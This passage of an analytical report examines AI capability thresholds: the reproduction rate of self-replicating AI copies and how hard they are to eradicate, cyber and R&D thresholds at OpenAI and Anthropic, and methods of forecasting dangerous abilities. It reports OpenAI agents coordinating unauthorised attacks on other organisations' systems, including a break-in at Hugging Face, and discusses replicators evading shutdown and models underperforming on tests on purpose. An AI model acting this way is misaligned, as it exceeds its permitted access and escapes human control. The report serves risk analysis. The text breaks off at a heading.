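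Defenders can lower R without changing the AI. If they remove each copy after one day instead of 10, an R of 3.3 drops to 0.33. The population shrinks whenever R is below 1, so they don't have to catch every copy. But Air and colleagues found that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up another, much less time than a human security team usually needs to respond. Large file transfers and busy processors, the most visible signs of replication, are also routine wherever people work with AI.

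Most replication tests don't include any attempt to remove copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more demanding scenario, in which an automated process periodically shuts down running services to reclaim resources. Copies can be lost in this test, but the process doesn't search for hidden ones as a security team would.

An AI could also pay for its hardware, in which case R depends on its income. Air and colleagues price the processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day to run. Suppose setting up another copy costs $100 and each copy lasts 50 days (both figures are invented).

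| Income per copy per day | Daily surplus | Time to pay for a new copy | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | $0 | Never | 0 |
| $37 | $1 | 100 days | 0.5 |
| $38 | $2 | 50 days | 1 |
| $40 | $4 | 25 days | 2 |

An 8% increase in income, from $37 to $40, raises R from 0.5 to 2. A population whose income is close to its costs could therefore cross the threshold after a small improvement in skill or a small fall in the price of computing. The same sensitivity also helps defenders, since freezing a few accounts or raising prices slightly would push R back down.

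### Copies that help each other

So far each copy has worked alone, and R has not depended on the number of copies. Crawley and Tanaka also consider AIs that work together on each break-in and all use the access they gain. Larger groups succeed more often, so R rises with population size. Ecologists call a similar pattern the strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it.

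In their model, the chance of failure falls as a power of the useful work a group does, and that work grows as a power of the number of AIs. If one AI working alone succeeds with probability p₁, a group of N succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) · N^(−γ)

where γ measures how much collaboration helps. Suppose that γ is 0.05, that an AI alone succeeds 5% of the time, and that the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. (All three figures are invented.) A group of 10 then succeeds 15% of the time and shrinks. A group of 100 succeeds about 25% of the time and grows. The critical size is about 31, and if the success rate of a single AI rises from 5% to 10%, it falls to about 11.

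In this case R can cross 1 while the model stays the same, so neither benchmark indices nor the results of single-agent tests would change. The crossing would come from someone running more copies, or from the copies finding a way to communicate. This is plausible, because in a 2026 incident OpenAI's agents used a message board they had created to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems.

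Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't claim its numbers are realistic. It assumes that machines never run short and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. The second assumption is especially doubtful, since 1,000 AIs that exchange messages leave far more traces than one. If the removal rate grows faster with N than the success rate does, collaboration won't produce a takeoff.

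### How hard eradication would be

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) treats replicating AIs as a separate class of threat. Air and colleagues summarise the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Their potential scale is worrying because an AI can turn money directly into more skilled labour, while a human criminal group has to recruit and train each member.

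Eradication would probably be difficult. Computing hardware is spread among many owners in many countries, some of whom do little to vet their customers. A population could split into separate groups that operate differently, so finding one wouldn't reveal the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and criminal hacking networks, even though their members have only human abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copies that hide better or earn more will tend to replace the rest, which would raise R over time even if no developer improved the model.

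Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A population with R slightly above 1 seems to belong in the first group, at least while it is small. Governments could lower R by tightening controls on computing power or, in an extreme case, disconnecting parts of the internet. They might hesitate because these measures would themselves do a lot of damage, and the damage would increase as the population spread.

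The opposing view is that the first replicators would be few and weak. Running the most capable models takes specialised hardware, and an AI would first have to steal or recreate their weights. Early replicators would therefore probably use open models, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated to be four to eight months behind the best closed ones. They would compete for hardware with companies that have far more of it, and the people trying to remove them would have better AI. The few providers of commercial models could cut off replicators that used those models through stolen accounts. Replicators would also become easier to find as they grew.

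This view seems right about the first replicators, and even its opponents can accept that surviving on rented computers is far from taking over the world. The view is less convincing about later replicators, because a population that survives could switch to better open models as developers release them, so its initial weakness might not last.

Small outbreaks, like other failed early attempts, could serve as a warning. The average outbreak that starts from one copy contains 1/(1 − R) copies, so investigators could estimate R from the outbreaks they find. If R rose from 0.5 by 0.1 a year, the average outbreak would grow from 2 copies to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 before R reached 1 in the fifth year. That would give several years of fairly clear warning if investigators found the outbreaks and counted the copies correctly. If R rose as abruptly as Claude's success rate did between November 2025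 and February 2026, it could pass 1 before investigators had found enough outbreaks to estimate it.

Outbreaks that die out also give replicators chances to improve. Suppose that 1,000 copies escape with R = 0.9, and that one in every thousand new copies acquires a method that raises R to 1.5 for it and its descendants. The original population will produce about 9,000 new copies before it dies out, and about nine of them will have the better method. Each of those has a one-in-three chance of founding a line that survives, so the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If defenders had kept R at 0.5, the original population would have produced only about 1,000 new copies, and the chance of a surviving line would have been about 28%. Reducing R is therefore worthwhile even when it is already below 1.

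## Whether overall indexes registered the cyber and AI research thresholds

AI companies had largely dropped replication from their safety thresholds by 2026, but two other thresholds drew much attention that year. OpenAI moved its newest models from one level of cyber danger to the next within seven months. At Anthropic, outside evaluators found that AI models were improving about twice as fast as before, and a member of their organisation concluded that the company had passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising at about the same rate throughout.

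### How far one ability can move an index

If a model's score on one of 40 equally weighted tests goes from 0% to 60% and the other scores stay the same, the average rises by 1.5 percentage points, too little to stand out.

The ECI can be even less sensitive than an average to one surprising result, because it is fitted as the ability C that best accounts for all of a model's scores together. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 40 tests, each with a steepness of 0.1 per index point, and that a model gets exactly the expected 50% on 39 of them. On the last test, its predicted score is 5%, but it gets 60%. Raising C by one point would raise the prediction for that test by only about 0.5 percentage points, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there. It would also make each of the other 39 predictions 2.5 points too high. The best compromise raises C by about 0.1 points, less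 than three days' progress at 15 points a year.

This calculation holds each test's difficulty fixed. The real fit estimates difficulty too, so an unexpectedly high score may partly lower the test's estimated difficulty instead of raising the model's estimated ability. By contrast, if the model beat expectations by 2.5 percentage points on all 40 tests, C would rise by a full point. The ECI therefore responds well to broad improvement but poorly to unusual success in one field. It also lacks many of the benchmarks relevant to cyberattacks.

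### The index from 2024 to 2026

Growth in the ECI has sped up at least once. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

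| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The models in the table gained about 30 points in two years, or about 15 a year. The rate for the last step, from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra, was about 16 a year, so 2026 does not look exceptional by these figures.

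The index is too imprecise to rule out a modest change, though. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

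### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished in 6 of 10.

The share of attacks completed jumped from zero to 30% and then 60%, but the average number of steps completed could have risen much more gradually. The last column of the table shows what the averages would be if Mythos had reached only step 16, Opus's average, in every attempt it failed to finish.

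| Model | Attacks finished | Average steps on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 30% | 20.8 |
| Later checkpoint | 60% | 25.6 |

The average would then rise by about five steps each time. For the same attempts, a plot of steps would show steady progress, while a plot of finished attacks would show a new ability.

The average number of steps completed also has a weakness as a measure. It is the same for a model that always gets stuck at step 16 and a model that finishes half its attacks and fails at once in the other half, though only the second can take over the network. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended an attack, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one attack in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, which suggests that a few steps were much harder than the rest and that Mythos could do something at those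 steps that Opus could not. The jump therefore probably reflects both the choice of measure and a real difference between the models.

The samples are too small to estimate either increase precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Two models that both finish 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons of this size, so the apparent doubling between checkpoints may be partly luck. Finishing a simulated attack also does not show that a model could succeed against people who are watching for one.

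The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that Mythos then exceeded that faster trend. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizons.

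The general index would have been a better guide than the institute's first estimate. The ECI rises 15 points a year, and every 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling every four months. That conversion applies to general software tasks, so the match with cyber tasks may be a coincidence. But it suggests that cyber ability mostly kept pace with general ability up to early 2026, and that only the results above the 4.7-month trend need a special explanation.

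### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's safety policy ranks the danger from a model's cyber abilities. The company first treated a model as "High" when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "Critical", the more serious level, for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at that level.

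At the ECI's usual rate, the best models would gain 8 to 9 points in the seven months between the two designations. With the steepness of 0.4 used in the first section's example, 8 points would raise a model's chance of success at a task from 20% to 86%. OpenAI's models could therefore have gone from one level to the next through ordinary progress, with no sudden gain specific to hacking.

Both designations were judgements. The February one was precautionary, so the model may have been below the level OpenAI assigned it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, which may also have changed how cautiously OpenAI judged its models. Staff then had a real attack to consider as well as test scores. The seven months between the designations measure how quickly OpenAI's judgement changed, which is only a rough guide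 to how quickly its models' abilities changed.

### Whether Mythos was a leap

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, from public and internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from the AECI scores that Mythos Preview was a leap, because it scored well above the straight line that Anthropic's earlier models had followed. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, eight months of progress would be about 10 points. If the growth rate instead changed with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the later rate is 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier one.

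In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives reasons for caution. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the industry trend, although Anthropic's own index makes this less clear. A very good result on long tasks is only one data point, and it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't keep repeating. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

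These positions are compatible if Anthropic had previously been behind the leaders. Mythos could then have been a leap for Anthropic and still have been near the trend for the industry. Until Mythos, Anthropic's largest models belonged to its Opus family. A developer that introduces a larger class of model may get a one-off gain, after which each family improves along its own trend. Opus 4.7 came after Mythos Preview but was far weaker, which is hard to explain if better research methods alone had made Mythos so good.

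The AECI alone also can't show a jump specific to hacking. If Mythos was about eight months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend line in every area, that general lead might be enough to explain its success at the 32-step attack. To identify a separate jump in cyber ability, researchers would have to compare its cyber results with those of other models at the same overall score.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

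The second threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives an unusually close look inside a leading developer. It draws on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, records of spending on AI agents, and surveys of employees. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

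METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Improvements usually get harder to find, and progress depends on compute, so doubling the pace should take a remarkable increase in other inputs. But AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the staff on the project concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

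The result depends on how one draws the lines. Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The index estimate implies an increase of 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times.

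The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times normal, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A researcher who finishes code in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to run. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people rather than doing research by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change.

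METR found no major bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. The AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with real tasks, but it can't settle whether the AECI does this for Anthropic. It used little or no data from the company, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

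### What unreleased models added

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's long commentary on METR's findings, says that an outside observer looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The figures for unreleased models make this much harder to argue.

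A one-off jump and a faster rate of improvement look similar at first and diverge later. Suppose Anthropic's trend went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 when Opus 4.5 came out. Five months later, a model on the faster trend would be 5.5 points above the old one, the same as after a one-off jump of 5.5 points. After eleven months, a model on the faster trend would be about 12 points above the old one, while the one-off jump would still add only 5.5. Distinguishing the two requires scores from the most recent models, which a company is least likely to have released.

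METR had scores for three new internal models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. With these models, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9-fold, from the 1.7-fold that Anthropic had published with a small model, Haiku 5.5.

A mixture of the two patterns also fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before matched the points quite well. Assuming that Mythos took ten weeks to affect research raised the figure to 1.7. The writer tentatively thinks progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. But the error bars are large, and the writer warns that the apparent pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

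An overall index can miss progress in AI research ability, as one unreleased model shows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, thezvi compares Model 2's scores on two measures. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have built the model for internal work and not tried to give it a full range of general skills.

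That explanation is a guess, and one test isn't proof of a threshold. Mythos 5 also scored below Mythos Preview, so the results don't rise consistently from one model to the next. Still, a company that wants faster research has a strong incentive to train a model for research and neglect the other skills that a general index measures, so the index is least informative about the models that could speed up AI development most.

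### Whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

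Neither Anthropic's data nor METR's can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public sentence would think that Anthropic had checked and found it was below the threshold, while a reader of the private report would think that Anthropic couldn't tell whether it was. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL.

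METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, read her colleagues' work and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's thresholds. She wrote, speaking for herself, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed".

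In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all the research by itself.

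ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to the November assessment by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. He promised that the company would publish its analysis in the coming weeks, including where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

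Outsiders can't resolve the matter themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That concern is real, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, has several plausible interpretations. The published text identifies one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation of the acceleration only as a factor other than AI, with the factor itself redacted.

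### One speed-up for each laboratory

The most interesting challenge to METR's explanation uses Epoch AI's public index, the ECI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a comment posted after METR's assessment, points out that the ECI's growth rate doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast and overtook the others to become the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and they then caught up.

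On this account, each laboratory sped up once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the frontier might now be moving at four times its early rate, but it isn't. Few people attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI agents, because agents weren't good enough to help much with research. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later speed-up shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

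Some of METR's findings support this explanation. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth before then may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that compute growth hadn't accelerated, but the explanation could still hold, since a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without buying more. The frontier's steady rise of 14 to 16 points a year also fits, because if Anthropic was catching up, the overall index would barely change until Anthropic took the lead.

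The account is less convincing about the second half of 2026. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time, and the unreleased models kept moving further from the old trend. A single change in training method can make the trend line steeper once, but it gives no particular reason for the line to steepen again. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses so much of training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If so, gains from reinforcement learning should soon weaken, whereas gains from AI assistance should grow as the assistants improve.

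The two explanations are hard to separate with only a year of data since the change, and both are probably partly right. METR's figure of 80% could be correct, but the published evidence supports it much less firmly than it supports the acceleration. The ECI's steadiness is not strong evidence against that figure, because the public index doesn't include the models that Anthropic's researchers were using.

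## Whether a crossing can be forecast or caught by testing

The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold was about whether the company had already crossed it. A steep rise in a dangerous ability matters less if people have advance warning. Developers can try to forecast the rise from weaker models, or test new models often enough to catch the ability while it is still weak.

### Extending the curve from weaker models

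The simplest forecast extends a curve of pass rates. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI used much smaller training runs to predict how often the full model would solve programming problems. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, credit OpenAI with forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute. But this method works only if the small models already succeed sometimes, because there is no trend to extend if they all score at chance.

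Few outsiders can afford a series of training runs, but they can test models that already exist. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* does this with 77 open models from 21 families. It condenses each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which together capture about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly general ability, captures nearly 80% by itself. The predicted score on a new task is then

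score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where the researchers fit the β's and α to the task. This is the success curve from the first section with three abilities instead of one.

The team fitted its curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. It also published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well. On two collections of agent tasks, the method predicted GPT-4's scores from those of much weaker models. An outsider could therefore have foreseen some of the apparent jumps. But like the ECI, the method relies on standard benchmark scores, so it can't predict an ability that varies independently of them.

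Such neat relationships may also be uncommon. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related test scores to loss, and found that only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve. On the rest, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

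Small choices in testing could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another that offered fewer answer options. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could also reverse the ranking of two sets of training data.

Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the observational method fits exactly that shape, so the 39% figure isn't the share of abilities that can be forecast. In one case, no trend appeared because the models tested had too narrow a range of losses. Still, these were well-known benchmarks with plenty of data, and forecasters have less reason to expect a predictable curve for a dangerous ability that few people have measured.

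### Training a weak model on the task

If every existing model scores at chance, a developer can train one on the task itself to find out how close it is. Snell and colleagues took saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage of scaling, than models that saw only a few examples in a prompt. More examples moved the starting point earlier still. The team described this shift with the formula

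E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The researchers then checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
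|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute grew fourfold a year, the forecast would give about a year's notice on MMLU and less than six months' notice on CommonsenseQA. If the developer's next model used ten times the compute of its last, that model would have been beyond the forecast's range on all four tasks.

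The error margin that Snell and colleagues allowed works for small models but would be far too loose near the frontier. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point, though many came much closer. By the refitted Chinchilla formula in the first section, a model of Chinchilla's size would need about 300 times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats. Even Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gives about 30 times.

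As a harder test, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, normally solved only 0.16% of them. The formula predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The team could not check this prediction because there was no larger Llama 2 model.

Fine-tuning often requires several hundred examples. These are easy to find for mathematics problems, but nobody has hundreds of worked examples of an AI escaping its developer's control. Snell and colleagues also suspect that the method works less well for agents, which must combine many skills. It is most promising for the separate parts of a dangerous plan, such as finding a known kind of software weakness.

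### Rare behaviour in wide use

A model can also become dangerous because more people use it, even if it doesn't improve. A developer might test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict from the small sample how a model would behave across the much larger number of requests.

The researchers estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much larger, and the largest grew predictably with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. The researchers fitted this power law to the ten riskiest requests in their sample and extended it to larger values of n.

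As an invented example, suppose each of the riskiest 1% of requests has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and each of the riskiest 0.1% has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives the following.

| Number of requests | Approximate chance that the riskiest one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
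| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Nobody would see a harmful answer in the small test, but in wide use someone would eventually find a request that produced one after a few dozen attempts.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances to forecast the risk at 90,000 requests. 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and tested whether any would lead it to choose options that gained it power, kept it running or moved its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of only five percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently in a real task.

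The largest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in requests, far short of billions. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but real attackers adapt to what they see. It gives no information about the next model. It is useful here mainly because it shows that developers can measure an ability well below the level at which an ordinary test would record a success.

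### A warning from inside the network

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for signs within a single training run that an ability was about to appear. The ability was copying repeated sequences using the induction heads described earlier, and the warning sign was the formation of the previous-token head that induction heads rely on.

Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its warning came a median of only 50 steps ahead, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

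A useful warning sign must also be absent when the ability isn't going to develop. Howe trained networks that couldn't learn to copy, for instance because their training text contained no repetition, and the warning sign appeared in none of ten such runs. Howe then built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying. There, the warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the network couldn't learn to copy. A stricter rule, which also required some improvement in copying itself, gave no false alarms in either language. However, having no false alarms in ten runs per language is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

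The time between the warning and the ability's arrival depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, more than doubled that time. But the warning came at a fairly constant fraction, about 84%, of the time the ability took to arrive. If that held for a frontier model, the warning for an ability that arrived at the end of a three-month run would come about two weeks earlier.

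This single-author preprint covers one simple ability in very small networks, and Howe doesn't claim that the findings apply to frontier models. Researchers knew in advance which internal part to watch, but nobody knows this for most dangerous abilities. A large developer also can't train 30 copies of its best model, plus versions in which the ability is blocked, to calibrate an alarm. The false alarms are perhaps the most useful result for designing such a system, because they show that a necessary part of an ability can form for reasons unrelated to that ability.

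### The elicitation gap

A forecast relies on accurate measurements of existing models, but tests can miss much of what a model can do. Training loss is fixed once a developer finishes the main training run, but better prompts, tools or further training can still make the model more capable. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test brings out and what someone could bring out with more effort. Because of this gap, a poor test result gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

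*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such improvements, including web browsing, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It compares them by estimating how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Most had the same effect as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

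These figures can be converted into months of progress using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute as an example of baseline progress. If that growth took a year, a fivefold gain would equal about nine months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 16 months. Either gain could arrive in an afternoon without changing the model's loss.

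The estimates are old and come from a survey of other people's results. Developers now use many of the techniques routinely, so a test that includes them already closes part of the gap. The gains also vary by task and can't simply be multiplied together. But a gap remains. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some agent tasks, elicitation mattered much more than model version. On such tasks, two careful teams' results for the same model could differ by more than one team's results for that model and its successor.

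Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task before testing it narrows the gap between its test results and what it can do, and may also help if the model is deliberately underperforming. Attackers can also fine-tune any model whose weights are public, and they have years to try, so a developer that tests an open model only once, before release, is trying to predict the best result anyone will ever get from it.

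### How much margin a test needs

Even an accurate test only describes a model on the day of the test. Suppose a developer tests every T months and needs R months to strengthen its safeguards after an alarm. In the worst case, the ability was just below the alarm level at one test, so nobody reacts until the next. It then keeps growing for T + R months. If it doubles every d months, and the test may understate it by a factor e, the alarm must go off when the ability is below the dangerous level by a factor of

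M = 2^((T + R)/d) × e

With a doubling every four months, a test every six months and three months to respond, the safety margin must be a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, just to cover growth over those nine months.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Response time | Growth to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2.8 times |
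| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4.8 times |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 5.7 times |

If the danger began with tasks that take a person 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at about 8.4 hours. Measurement error would lower that level further. For example, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size raises M to 26 and lowers the alarm to about an hour and a half, a level GPT-5 passed in 2025. A developer that followed this calculation would have sounded the alarm for a model that caused no catastrophe, and might have found it hard to persuade anyone to act on the next alarm.

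The margin must also allow for sudden jumps. By one estimate, Mythos Preview was about eight months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. A similar jump between tests would add two more doublings and raise the required margin from 4.8 to 19, even with perfect measurement.

The calculation differs for an ability measured by its success rate. In the first section's invented example, a model had a 1% chance of completing a task nine months before the chance reached 50%. A developer with the same nine-month delay would therefore need to raise the alarm at 1%. The developer would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Running 300 attempts is practical for a short programming task but not for a week-long simulated attack.

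Developers can shrink the margin by preparing safeguards before they need them, which reduces R. This is probably easier than improving the forecasts, and it helps even if the estimated doubling time is wrong.

### What the developers' policies require

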